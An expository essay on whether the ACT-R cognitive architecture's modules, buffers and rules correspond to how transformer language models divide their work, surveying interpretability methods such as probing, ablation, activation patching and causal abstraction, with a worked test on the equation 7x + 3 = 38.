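# Testing ACT-R's modules as an account of how neural networks divide labour

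## What ACT-R claims about the mind, and what a transformer is made of

ACT-R (Adaptive Control of Thought–Rational) is a theory of human cognition and a computer program that simulates it. John R. Anderson and Christian Lebiere developed it with many colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University. In the theory, the mind consists of specialised parts, such as a memory for facts and a system for vision, which work largely on their own and exchange only small amounts of information. Psychologists use the program to predict how long people take on tasks, from mental arithmetic to driving, and where they go wrong.

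A transformer is the neural network design behind current language models. It also has parts, a few standard kinds repeated in each layer, but they take on their jobs during training rather than by design. Training adjusts the network's numerical settings until it predicts text well. The trained network can solve equations, recall capital cities and keep to a goal over a long task, but how it divides that work among its parts is largely an open question.

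ACT-R is a detailed proposal about how the human mind divides its labour, and it may or may not also describe a transformer. A transformer that divides its labour differently would not refute ACT-R as a theory of people. It would only show that the theory does not carry over to that transformer.

### Where ACT-R came from

In 1990 the psychologist and computer scientist Allen Newell called for "unified theories of cognition". Psychologists had by then proposed separate mechanisms for recognising objects, locating them, remembering facts, learning skills, using language, doing arithmetic and detecting cheats. Newell complained that nobody had explained how such pieces combine into coherent behaviour. *An Integrated Theory of the Mind* (2004), by Anderson, Bothell and colleagues, quotes his summary, "It is one mind that minds them all", and starts from this problem.

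The kind of theory Newell wanted is called a cognitive architecture, a term borrowed from computing. Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird (1989), in *Symbolic architectures for cognition*, define it as "the fixed system of mechanisms that underlies and produces cognitive behavior". Newell's candidate was Soar, and Anderson's was ACT-R.

ACT-R grew in stages from HAM, a simulation of memory for facts that Anderson and Gordon Bower published in 1973 (Ritter, Tehranchi and Oury, *ACT-R*, 2019). In 1976 Anderson added a second memory, for how to do things, and named the result ACT. The "Rational" came in the 1990s from Anderson's method for choosing between candidate mechanisms, which is to assume that the mind is close to optimal for its environment and prefer the mechanism that would perform best there. The simulated eyes and hands came from a rival architecture, EPIC. In 2001, version 5 split the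 store for goals into one for what the person is trying to do and one for the state of the problem.

This history gives some guidance on what to look for in a network. Ritter and colleagues judge ACT-R strongest at modelling memory, which is where it began. The separation of goals from problem states is a fairly late revision.

### Modules, buffers, chunks and rules

A module in ACT-R is a part that handles one kind of information. The modules that matter most here are these:

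- The declarative module stores facts and finds one on request. Anderson's group also calls it the retrieval module.
- The procedural module holds rules for what to do and applies them.
- The goal module keeps track of the current intention.
- The imaginal module holds and transforms the current state of a problem, such as a half-solved equation that appears nowhere on the page.
- The visual and manual modules identify objects and control the hands. There are simpler modules for hearing and speech.

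Anderson and colleagues (2004) do not commit themselves to an exact number of modules, but they are firmer about how modules communicate. Each module places its results in one or more small stores called buffers, and the procedural module can respond only to what is in those buffers. Anderson and colleagues compare this limit with human awareness. People notice the object they are attending to, not everything in the visual field, and they have in mind the fact they have just recalled, not the whole of long-term memory.

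A buffer holds at most one chunk, ACT-R's unit of factual knowledge. A chunk is a small record with labelled slots. *An Operational Semantics for the Cognitive Architecture ACT-R* (Gall and Frühwirth, 2017) uses the example of a child who has just learned to count. One chunk has 1 in its "number" slot and 2 in its "successor" slot, the next has 2 and 3, and so on up to ten.

Knowledge of how to do things takes a different form, the production rule. This is an if-then rule whose "if" side tests the buffers and whose "then" side changes them. It can overwrite slots in a buffer, empty a buffer, or send a module a request. Gall and Frühwirth's child needs only one rule in order to keep counting:

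- If the goal buffer has X as the current number, and the retrieval buffer holds the fact that Y follows X,
- then make Y the current number in the goal buffer, and ask declarative memory for the fact about what follows Y.

If the goal is at 1 and the fact "2 follows 1" has been retrieved, the rule matches with X = 1 and Y = 2, moves the goal to 2 and requests the next fact. When "3 follows 2" is retrieved, the same rule matches again with X = 2 and Y = 3.

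Without the chunk "3 follows 2", the child counts to 2 and gets stuck, though the rule is intact. If the child loses the rule instead, they cannot count at all, but every fact is still in memory, and another rule could use the chunk to answer what comes after 2. Damage to facts and damage to procedures therefore have different symptoms, which makes the division testable in principle.

ACT-R attaches numbers to its symbols. Each chunk has an activation, which rises with recent and frequent use and affects how quickly the chunk is retrieved. Each rule has a utility, which affects whether it is selected over competing rules. Rules cannot read these numbers. Laird (2022), in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, describes a "wall" between the contents of memory and the statistics that the architecture keeps about them. An ACT-R model can access the statistics only indirectly, for example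 through how long a retrieval took.

### One rule at a time

ACT-R runs in cycles. In each cycle, one rule that matches the pattern in the buffers fires, and the buffers change. A cycle takes about 50 milliseconds in people, an estimate also used in several other architectures.

The visual module processes the whole visual field at once, the declarative module searches many memories at once, and the two can work at the same time. But two bottlenecks limit this parallel processing. Each buffer holds only one chunk, so a person retrieves one memory at a time, and only one rule fires per cycle.

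An experiment by Schumacher and colleagues shows how parallel work and a bottleneck can coexist. Participants practised two easy tasks. In one, they heard a tone and said whether it was low, middle or high, which took 445 milliseconds on average. In the other, they saw a mark and pressed a key for its position, which took 279 milliseconds. When they did both at once, the times were 456 and 283 milliseconds, hardly any slower.

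Michael Byrne and Anderson built an ACT-R model of the experiment, and it predicted almost perfect time-sharing despite the theory's central bottleneck. Detecting a tone takes longer than detecting a position, so the two tasks usually need the rule system at different times. Anderson and colleagues (2004) estimated that when two well-practised tasks do need it at the same time, they should delay one another by at most 50 milliseconds. In a later analysis, other researchers found some interference after long practice, probably 20 to 40 milliseconds, but argued against a central bottleneck.

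There is evidence that some modules connect directly, bypassing the rules, and ACT-R's developers accept that the theory may have to include such connections.

### Solving 7x + 3 = 38

Anderson, Fincham and colleagues (2008), in *A central circuit of the mind*, use this equation to show the modules working together. Slightly simplified, the solution goes like this:

1. The visual module encodes the equation piece by piece, placing fragments such as "+ 3" in its buffer. Rules pass them on to the imaginal module, which builds up the representation 7x + 3 = 38.
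2. A rule recognises the pattern, an unknown term with a number added to it, and sets the goal module to a new state: get rid of the + 3.
3. A rule asks declarative memory for the result of 38 − 3. The module searches its facts and places one chunk in the retrieval buffer: 38 − 3 = 35.
4. A rule carries the 35 over to the imaginal module, which changes the problem to 7x = 35.
5. A rule recognises the new pattern, a number multiplying the unknown, and the goal changes to getting rid of the 7. Declarative memory supplies 35 / 7 = 5.
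6. The imaginal module now holds x = 5. A last rule sends the manual module a request to press the 5 key.

The rules in this list do not contain the number 35, so they would also solve 4x + 9 = 21 if given other facts. The facts in declarative memory are not about equations, so they could also be used to split a bill.

Four operations keep recurring: choosing an action, changing the goal, retrieving a fact and updating the problem. Anderson and colleagues (2008) remark that it is hard to devise a task that leaves any of them out. This makes the theory hard to test, in a brain or in a network, because modules that are always active together are hard to tell apart. The experimenter has to change the task so that it demands more of one module but not the others, for instance by making a fact harder to recall while keeping the number of steps the same.

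The line between facts and rules also shifts with practice. A beginner retrieves facts and applies general rules to them. With repetition, ACT-R merges these steps into a single rule, a process Anderson named knowledge compilation. After enough practice, a person might have a rule that goes straight from 7x = 35 to x = 5, with the arithmetic fact built into it. Common sums appear very many times in a language model's training data, so if the model handled them without anything resembling a retrieval, that alone would be weak evidence against an ACT-R-like division.

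### The architecture and the task model

In the walk-through above, ACT-R supplies only the modules, the buffers, the cycle and the equations behind them. A researcher supplied the plan of removing the 3 before the 7, the rules that carry it out, and the arithmetic facts. The size of each fact is also the researcher's choice. A legitimate ACT-R model can retrieve 38 − 3 whole, as above, or subtract digit by digit, as the 2008 paper's illustration suggests by giving "8 − 3" as a retrieval cue.

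*Activity in the fronto-parietal network indicates numerical inductive reasoning beyond calculation*, a brain-imaging study that uses ACT-R, repeats the common comparison of the architecture to the mind's fixed hardware and of models to software that runs on it. Gall and Frühwirth make the same distinction more formally. In their account, the architecture defines which actions exist, what each does and how the system selects a rule, while the model defines the chunk types and the rules. For example, Dario Salvucci's driving model, which Ritter and colleagues describe, adds knowledge about lanes, other cars and turning to an unchanged ACT-R and connects its simulated eyes and hands to a car simulator.

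*Endogenous Control and Task Representation* (Stocco and Anderson, 2008) shows how much the software contributes. Students solved equations such as 8x − 2 = 36 − 6, or versions with letters in place of numbers. In half the trials, the screen showed the updated equation after every step. In the other half, the original stayed up and the students had to keep the intermediate forms in their heads. Working in their heads, they took an average of 6.5 seconds to solve a numerical equation and 5.3 seconds to solve a lettered one. Both kinds took under 4 seconds when the screen showed the updates.

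The researchers then inferred a strategy from these times. When students had to keep track in their heads, the first keypress took about equally long for numbers and for letters. Since letters require no arithmetic, the researchers reasoned that nobody was doing arithmetic before the first keypress, and that the model should do it later. They wrote rules accordingly, estimated two timing parameters, and obtained a correlation of 0.96 between the model's times and the students'.

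That is good modelling practice, but the correlation is only modest evidence for the architecture, because the same times had shaped the strategy. Data not used to write the rules provide a better test, and Stocco and Anderson went on to compare the model with brain scans. Still, an ACT-R model may fit because of the researcher's rules rather than the architecture, and if it fails, a defender can blame the rules and keep the architecture.

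Newell and colleagues write that "the architecture does not by itself determine behavior." A person's goal, knowledge and surroundings determine much of it. They add that if an architecture supported these perfectly, it would not show in behaviour at all. It shows in imperfections such as slowness, slips and interference between similar memories. Two systems that both answer x = 5 may therefore have little in common inside, and a transformer's right answers are among the least informative evidence about how it works.

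A fair comparison with a network has to rest on commitments that ACT-R keeps across task models. The separation of facts from rules, the narrow buffers and the single rule per cycle are safer choices than the list of modules. Laird notes that the set of modules is fixed for any one ACT-R agent but varies between agents, and that many researchers add modules for a particular task, such as extra buffers for the intermediate results of language processing. Any claim that ACT-R predicts a module for a given function therefore needs checking.

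### The Common Model of Cognition

ACT-R shares some of these commitments with other architectures. In 2017 John Laird, Christian Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom compared ACT-R with two others, Soar and Sigma, and described what the three had in common. That description is now known as the Common Model of Cognition. Lebiere is one of ACT-R's developers, and Laird and Rosenbloom are the leading figures behind Soar and Sigma.

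The Common Model of Cognition has a working memory that holds whatever is currently in use, connected to a procedural memory for skills, a declarative memory for knowledge, and modules for perception and movement. *Mapping Neural Theories of Consciousness onto the Common Model of Cognition* (Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues, 2025) explains that procedural memory can examine and change all of working memory, while declarative memory can access only its own buffer there, which it uses to receive requests and return results. Sixteen further assumptions cover how the parts operate, including a cycle of about 50 milliseconds.

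The model has no module for planning or language. In the model, complex abilities come from long sequences of simple cycles. *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition* (Laird, Lebiere and colleagues, 2025) would treat even thinking about one's own thinking this way, with some extra information in working memory and no new module to supervise the others. Laird also states that learning can change only what the modules contain, not the modules themselves or the connections between them.

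*2017 Symposium*, a University of Southern California Institute for Creative Technologies web page about a meeting on the model, explains that features are often left out of the model because researchers have yet to agree on them. Their absence does not necessarily mean that researchers think the mind lacks them.

The architectures differ most in working memory. ACT-R's working memory consists only of its buffers, so a model that needs to keep several intermediate results must store them in declarative memory and retrieve them later. Soar's working memory can grow without limit. Laird thinks this makes it easier to build complex agents in Soar, but makes Soar less likely to reproduce the limits of human short-term memory.

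These differences affect what a test on a transformer could establish. If a network had nothing like one-chunk buffers, ACT-R's version of working memory would not describe it, but Soar's still might. Finding no division between facts and procedures would count against the whole family as a description of networks.

### What a transformer is made of

Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced the transformer in 2017 for translation. Language models built on it take in text and produce a probability for every possible next piece. To write a sentence, the model picks a piece, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

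A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks. It starts by looking up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers still use for experiments because it is easy to analyse, has 768 numbers per token. Larger models have many thousands.

From then on, every position in the text has its own running vector, and the layers work on these vectors in turn. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. Researchers call this shared channel the residual stream. Because layers only add, whatever an early layer writes remains available to all later ones unless one of them cancels it. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary and computes the probabilities from these scores.

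Each layer has two parts. The first is attention, which moves information between positions. It consists of several attention heads working side by side, twelve per layer in GPT-2 small. For every position, a head multiplies the running vector by three tables of learned weights and so obtains a query, a key and a value. The query at one position stands for what the head is searching for there, the key for what a position has to offer to such a search, and the value for what the head will copy if the two match. The head compares the query at position *i* with the key at each position *j* up to and including *i*, and turns the comparisons into weights:

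$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here *d* is the length of the query and key vectors, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores in a workable range. The formula is the softmax function, which makes all the weights positive and makes them add up to one. It also exaggerates differences, so a key that matches clearly better than the others gets nearly all the weight. The head then forms the weighted average of the values, Σ<sub>j</sub> a<sub>ij</sub> v<sub>j</sub>, multiplies it by a fourth table of learned weights, and adds the result to the stream at position *i*.

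A head has two separable jobs. Its query-key weights determine which positions it takes information from, and its value-output weights determine what information it copies from them. Given the text "7x + 3 = 38, so 7x =", a head at the last position might put most of its attention on "38" and copy some information about that number. Experiments would be needed to show whether a given model has such a head.

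The second part of the layer is the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which handles each position by itself:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\, f(W_{\text{in}}\, x + b_{\text{in}}) + b_{\text{out}}$$

The first table of weights, W<sub>in</sub>, expands the vector, usually to about four times its length. The function *f* then suppresses most of the negative values, and W<sub>out</sub> shrinks the result to the original size. Each entry in the expanded vector is a neuron, and GPT-2 small has 3,072 of them in every layer. A neuron responds to a certain pattern in the stream and then adds its own pattern to the stream. In this standard design, the MLPs hold about two thirds of the weights in the layers. An MLP receives no direct input from other positions, so any information about the 38 that the MLP at the last token uses must have arrived through attention.

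The designer, then, does build in one division of labour, with attention moving information between positions and the MLPs processing it within each position. ACT-R divides the mind by the kind of knowledge each part handles, whereas the two formulas above make no distinction between kinds of knowledge. The design therefore does not guarantee that attention corresponds to ACT-R's memory retrieval, or the MLPs to its store of facts or its rules.

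Training determines the rest. The weights start out as random numbers, so the twelve heads in a layer are interchangeable at first. The training program shows the network a stretch of text, measures how much probability it gave to the token that came next, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have raised that probability. It repeats this over a very large amount of text. Developers then train the model further on tasks and on people's judgements of its answers. Nobody assigns a specialism to any head or neuron at any stage. Many recent models split each MLP into "experts" and send each token to only a few of them, and training also determines what each expert does.

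### Superposition

Examining neurons one at a time mostly fails to reveal the resulting specialities, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has neurons. A feature here is any property of the text that the network tracks, such as "this is French" or "this number is even".

A vector with 768 entries has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another, but far more fit if they only need to be nearly at right angles. Nelson Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic demonstrated this in 2022 with very small networks that had to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When several features were usually present together, the network kept the two most important and dropped the others. It kept all five when each was absent most of the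 time, with their directions spread out like the corners of a pentagon.

Rarity matters because a threshold can remove the interference from one feature but not always from two. Neighbouring corners of a pentagon are 72 degrees apart as seen from the centre. If only feature 1 is present, with strength 1, its own reading is 1, its two neighbours read 0.31 and the other two read −0.81. A threshold just above 0.31 removes all the false readings. But if features 1 and 3 are both present at strength 1, each reduces the other's reading to 0.19, while feature 2, which lies between them and is absent, reads 0.62. The same threshold then removes the two real features and keeps the false one. A network can tolerate such errors if the combination is rare enough.

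Superposition seriously complicates the search for modules. The contents of an ACT-R module sit in one place, apart from those of other modules, and a researcher can switch a module off. In a network with superposition, a fact about France and a step in long division may share neurons, and disabling those neurons would damage both. The network could still keep facts and procedures separate, as different directions in the same set of neurons, without giving either its own region.

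ACT-R's designers separated facts from rules and goals from problem states, put narrow buffers between the modules, and let only one rule fire at a time. Transformers' designers built in none of this. Which of ACT-R's divisions, if any, does training produce?

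## How a claim about modules can be tested inside a network

To find out which of ACT-R's divisions emerge from training, a researcher first has to turn each one into a falsifiable prediction about a transformer, because ACT-R's own predictions are mostly about people's response times and errors. The researcher then has to test each prediction inside the network, and some methods are much more convincing than others.

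An account at this level could help people investigate why a model misbehaved. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's interpretability team long tried to understand networks fully by breaking them into small components. Over the past year the team has moved towards work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing "model cognition at different levels of abstraction", partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. When such a model misbehaves, an investigator wants to know its goal, what it recalled and what it had worked out so far, which a list of active neurons does not show. ACT-R gives "goal", "retrieved fact" and "intermediate result" fairly exact meanings, so it is a natural candidate for describing these states, if it fits.

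### Four predictions

If a transformer keeps facts and rules in separate modules, as ACT-R does, damaging some of its parts should make it lose facts such as 38 − 3 = 35 but leave it able to work through an equation when the prompt supplies the arithmetic. Damaging other parts should impair its ability to work through the equation but leave its recall of facts intact. The prediction fails if every kind of damage impairs both abilities.

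ACT-R also has equations for memory, which predict that a fact is easier to retrieve if it has come up often or recently, and harder if its elements also occur in many other facts (the fan effect). A transformer normally puts every token through the same number of layers, so retrieval time is a poor measure of how hard a fact is to retrieve. Researchers have to measure something else, such as the probability the model gives to the right answer, or the weight an attention head gives to the right position. The prediction fails if frequency, recency and fan don't affect that measure, or if their effects don't follow the curves the equations predict.

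If a transformer, like ACT-R, has one-chunk buffers and fires one rule at a time, a small part of the running vector should carry everything that one module passes to another, and steps that need a rule should happen one at a time. The prediction fails if this information takes up most of the vector, or if the network takes several such steps at once. This seems the most likely of the four predictions to fail, because a transformer's heads work in parallel and all write to the same wide vector.

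Finally, ACT-R does not divide its central modules by topic. The same declarative memory supplies arithmetic facts and the names of capital cities, and the same imaginal module holds intermediate results when someone solves an equation or plans a journey. The prediction that networks share components across topics in this way fails if a network has separate components for mathematics, law and cooking.

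A network could pass some of these tests and fail others. For example, it might separate facts from procedures within both mathematics and geography, but share no components between the two subjects.

### Reading a state without touching it

Correlations are the easiest evidence to collect. For example, a neuron might be active whenever an equation calls for subtraction. Probing looks for correlations more systematically. The researcher records the running vector for many equations and trains a small separate classifier, called a probe, to recover some property from it, such as the intermediate result 35 in 7x + 3 = 38. If the probe succeeds on new equations, the vector contains that information.

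A network may not use the information that can be decoded from it. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, imagine throwing block letters into a pond and working out the word from the ripples. The ripples carry the information, but that doesn't show that the pond represents the word. Neuroscientists have the same problem. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite a study of human vision in which researchers could decode an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicted how people categorised the object.

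The probe may also compute the difference itself. The vector probably contains both the 38 and the 3, and a flexible enough probe could learn to subtract one from the other. A linear probe, which can only take weighted sums of the vector's entries, is much less able to do this. But as Davies and Khakzar (2024) point out in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, it also misses anything that the network encodes in a more complicated way.

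Readings of a network's internal activity are most useful for deciding where to intervene. The Jacobian lens, a recent tool, translates the activity of a middle layer into concepts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report an improved version that picks up the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. If such a tool shows an intermediate result such as "35" at a certain layer, a researcher can start by intervening there.

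### Damaging a part

Ablation means disabling a component and measuring what the network can no longer do. It is similar to studying brain injuries. It provides evidence about causes that a probe cannot, but it is difficult to say what the disabled component did.

The result of such a test depends heavily on what the researcher puts in the component's place. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, two-option questions about capital cities and picked out twelve neurons with strong effects. Setting them to zero cut the gap between the scores of the right and wrong answers by 27%, while setting twelve random neurons to zero did almost nothing. The effect of the selected neurons also carried over to rephrased and new questions. These results alone might have been taken as evidence of a module for capitals.

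Yavuz then replaced the same twelve neurons' values with those they had on other capital questions, and the margin barely changed. The neurons had nearly the same activity whatever the question. The answers depended on that constant signal, but this dependence doesn't show that the neurons stored the answers, and there was no sign that the signal contained anything about Paris or Stockholm.

The rest of the network can also react to the damage. Hu and colleagues compare this with zebra finches. Temporarily silencing one region of a finch's brain stops its song at once, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region, because the sudden silencing had also disrupted other circuits. In transformers, later components partly make up for heads that a researcher disables, by amounts that vary with the input. An ablation can therefore make a part look more or less important than it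 is.

Superposition adds to the problem. A finer kind of ablation avoids part of it by erasing a piece of information instead of a set of neurons. In iterative nullspace projection, which Millière and Buckner describe, the researcher trains a linear probe for a property, removes from the vector the direction that the probe relies on, and repeats this with new probes until no linear probe works. If the network then does worse at a task, it probably needed that information. This could test whether a network uses the 35 without assuming that any neuron is devoted to it.

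### Moving a state from one run to another

Activation patching replaces a component's activity on one input with its activity on another. Millière and Buckner give the example of "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Germany is". The researcher runs the model on the France prompt and saves its internal activity, then runs it on the Germany prompt, where it answers "Berlin". The researcher then runs the Germany prompt again, but overwrites one component's activity with the activity saved from the France prompt. If the model now answers "Paris", that component carried information that determines the answer.

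Patching can be more informative than ablation because the researcher can predict a specific new answer. Few of the many changes that could make a network name the wrong capital for Germany would make it answer "Paris".

Even so, part of the effect may be disruption. In another experiment, Yavuz used questions that take two steps, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to Scar. Copying in the activity of twelve neurons from the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" made the model favour "Simba" over "Scar". The same method reversed the model's preference in 28 of 32 cases across three small models, and patching random neurons never did. But activity copied from an unrelated two-step question also considerably reduced the original answer's lead, so the patch worked partly by disrupting that answer. A test of ACT-R should count only swaps that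 produce the predicted answer.

Large models have too many neurons for anyone to patch them one at a time. Attribution patching estimates the effects instead. Call the run that the researcher alters the base, and the run that supplies the new activity the source. If *a* is a component's activity and *m* is the model's margin on the base run, then

$$\Delta m \approx (a_{\text{source}} - a_{\text{base}}) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

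The first factor is the activation difference, and the second is the gradient, which is how steeply the margin changes as the activity changes slightly. For example, if a neuron's activity is 0.5 on the base and 2.0 on the source, and the gradient is −0.4, the estimated change in the margin is 1.5 × −0.4 = −0.6. The method takes very little compute because a single backward pass gives the gradients for all components.

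The formula assumes that the network's response is linear, which it may not be. If an attention head gives 99% of its weight to one position, a slight change in that position's key barely affects the head, so the gradient is close to zero. Swapping the whole key might still shift the head's attention elsewhere. Attribution patching is therefore weaker evidence than patching, and researchers use it to shortlist candidates. Yavuz, for example, used it to select the 300 most promising neurons for each two-step question, then patched them.

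### Double dissociation

None of this yet separates one module from another. Suppose that disabling part A lowers a model's score on fact questions from 90% to 40% and leaves its score on procedures at 90%. A might store facts, or fact questions might be so fragile that almost any damage affects them first. Now suppose that disabling part B lowers the score on procedures from 90% to 40% and leaves facts at 90%. Fragility cannot explain both results. This pattern, called a double dissociation, is the natural test of whether facts and procedures depend on different parts.

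A researcher can test thousands of candidate parts of a network, and some will look selective by chance. The researcher should therefore choose A and B using one set of questions and measure the damage on another.

The choice of tasks also matters, because if the fact questions are all about geography and the procedures are all algebra, the dissociation may be between words and numbers rather than between facts and procedures. A better test would compare "What is 38 − 3?" with an equation whose prompt lists every sum the model will need, then repeat the comparison in other subjects. Even then, a double dissociation shows only that two abilities depend on different parts, not that one part works like declarative memory or that the two exchange information through a buffer.

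### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction tests a whole account of how the parts work together. The researcher writes a simple algorithm for the task, which could be an ACT-R task model, and assigns each of its variables to a part of the network's state. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect on the answer as changing the matching part of the network's state.

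In practice, researchers take the changed values from other inputs, in what they call an interchange intervention. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, traces the use of this method in neural networks to work by Atticus Geiger and colleagues from 2021. Let *b* be the base input and *s* the source, let *V* be a variable in the algorithm *A*, and let *H* be the matching state in the network *N*. The intervention succeeds if

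$$N\big(b;\, H \leftarrow H(s)\big) = A\big(b;\, V \leftarrow V(s)\big)$$

On the left, the network runs on *b*, but the state *H* is replaced by the value it has when the input is *s*. On the right, the algorithm runs on *b*, and *V* is replaced by its value on *s*. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs for which the two answers agree.

Because of superposition, *H* will often not be a set of neurons. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of arithmetic in Llama models, describes a method for finding *H* in such cases, called distributed alignment search. The method keeps the network's weights fixed and searches for a few directions in the running vector such that swapping only the activity along them gives the answers the algorithm predicts.

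An accuracy of, say, 70% could mean that the algorithm is roughly right for every input, or exactly right for some and wrong for others. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) proposes sorting the inputs into groups within which swaps nearly always work. If an ACT-R model fitted only equations that require no carrying, for example, the researcher would know which part of the model to revise.

### Inserting 42 into 7x + 3 = 38

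A test could use a network that solves 7x + 3 = 38 without writing out the steps, since a network that wrote "7x = 35" first could read the intermediate result back from the text. In ACT-R's account, the imaginal module holds 7x = 35 halfway through, and would hold 7x = 42 if the equation were 7x + 3 = 45.

The researcher runs the network on 7x + 3 = 45 and saves the state that seems to hold the intermediate result, 42. The researcher then runs it on 7x + 3 = 38, replaces the matching state with the saved one, and lets the remaining layers finish. If that state does the imaginal module's job, those layers should divide 42, rather than 35, by 7, and the answer should change from 5 to 6.

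An answer of 6 would be encouraging but not conclusive, since 6 is also the solution of the source equation. The saved state might contain the finished answer, or merely the 45 from the question. Choosing a different base equation can separate these possibilities. In 3x + 9 = 24 the solution is again 5, but the possible contents of the inserted state now lead to different answers:

| What the inserted state supplies | Answer to 3x + 9 = 24 after the swap |
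|---|---|
| Nothing that the network uses | 5 |
| The 45 from the source equation | (45 − 9) / 3 = 12 |
| The intermediate result, 42 | 42 / 3 = 14 |
| The finished answer, 6 | 6 |

Only 14 fits the hypothesis, and it solves neither of the original equations. The researcher has to swap just the number on the right-hand side, which corresponds to one slot of an ACT-R chunk. Swapping in all of 7x = 42 would also copy the 7 and give 6 again.

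Another weakness of the original pair is that both equations require division by 7 next, so the swap could not have changed the next step even if the state had included the goal. The equation x + 3 = 45 is a better source because its intermediate result is also 42, but the only step left is to report it. If the researcher inserts that 42 into 7x + 3 = 38 and the answer is 6, the base run kept its plan to divide, as it should if goals and problem states are separate. An answer of 42 would mean that the swap transferred the source's plan along with the number.

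Several outcomes would count against the mapping:

- The predicted answer never appears, whichever layer, position or set of directions the researcher tries. The network then has no separate state for the intermediate result, at least in this task. A single failed attempt proves little, because the researcher may have looked in the wrong place.
- The next step always travels with the number. That would refute the separation of the imaginal module from the goal module.
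- The swap works only if the researcher replaces nearly the whole running vector. That would refute narrow buffers, though not Soar's larger working memory.
- The state works for equations but has no effect when the same 42 comes up in a word problem about apples. The network would then have something like an imaginal module for algebra, and not the general-purpose one that ACT-R describes.

Practice can merge the steps even in ACT-R, so the test is fairer with unfamiliar numbers, as in 23x + 17 = 638, where the steps are less likely to have merged.

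### Must a module be a place?

ACT-R's modules came from studies of behaviour, so there is little reason to expect them to be separate physical parts of a network. A web browser and a word processor on the same laptop do different jobs, but they share the processor and the memory chips, so damaging the hardware is unlikely to remove one and spare the other.

The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation for a system that processes information. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) illustrates them with a cash register. Its function is to add, its algorithm might be to add decimal digits from the right and carry, and its implementation might be gears or silicon. ACT-R's division of labour is mainly a claim about the algorithm, but ablating neurons or heads tests the implementation.

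The objection is sound, and it limits what ablation can refute. If every set of heads or neurons that holds facts also holds procedures, the two have no separate locations but may still be separate in function. An interchange intervention can test for this separation. It checks for the kind of independence that lets someone copy a browser's open tabs to another laptop without changing the document in the word processor. If no state in the network lets a researcher change the intermediate result without also changing the goal, it is hard to see how the two could belong to different modules.

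But a researcher who gives up on location has far more chances to find something that fits, because a running vector has far more possible directions than there are heads or neurons. Hu and colleagues advise treating the choice of unit (neuron, head, circuit or pattern across many neurons) as a hypothesis itself. For ACT-R, that means saying in advance what kind of unit would count as a buffer.

### Several accounts may fit the same network

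Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual tests of such explanations single out one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to check every circuit, meaning every subset of its neurons and connections that leads from input to output.

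The researchers found 85 circuits that each computed the function perfectly on their own. Each circuit had, on average, over 500 valid interpretations as a sequence of logical steps, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations. The researchers also started from two different algorithms and looked for each in the network. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000.

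Language models may also have separate parts that can do the same job. Yavuz tested every subset of the twelve patched neurons and found two subsets with no neurons in common that could each change the answer alone in 3 of 10 cases in one model, 7 of 10 in another and 7 of 8 in a third. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found circuits with different structures but interchangeable functions in Pythia language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

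An ACT-R model that fits a network perfectly may not be the only model that does. If the claim is about function, it matters little which neurons hold a value such as 42, or whether there are spare copies, though Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations. It is more worrying that two different algorithms fitted the same network.

It is probably best to test ACT-R against rival accounts. The equation 3x + 9 = 24 is useful because the accounts predict different answers (12, 14 and 6), so at most one can be right. If two accounts predict the same answer for every possible swap, choosing between them may not matter much for predicting or controlling the network.

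Requiring one mapping to cover many tasks should also reduce the number of mappings that fit. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logical functions at once, the number of valid explanations fell as the number of functions rose from one to four, then levelled off. A language model uses the same weights for thousands of tasks, and in ACT-R the same few modules serve all of them. A mapping that held across those tasks would be much harder to dismiss as a coincidence, although nobody has shown that the effect extends from toy networks to language models.

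### With enough freedom, anything fits

A more serious problem is that the mapping can be too flexible. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it if there is no limit on how complicated the mapping may be. The main assumptions are that a layer's state still identifies the input exactly, and that each possible answer can be produced by some state of that layer. The mapping can then amount to a lookup table that identifies the two inputs from their states and contains, for each pair, a new state that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. The researcher learns nothing about the network in this case, because the mapping itself produces the match.

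This also happens in practice. The researchers used a task in which a sentence introduces two people, one of them gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. They used a small neural network to map a simple algorithm for this task onto Pythia models. Interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% even on untrained models with random weights, so the same test could appear to find ACT-R in an untrained network.

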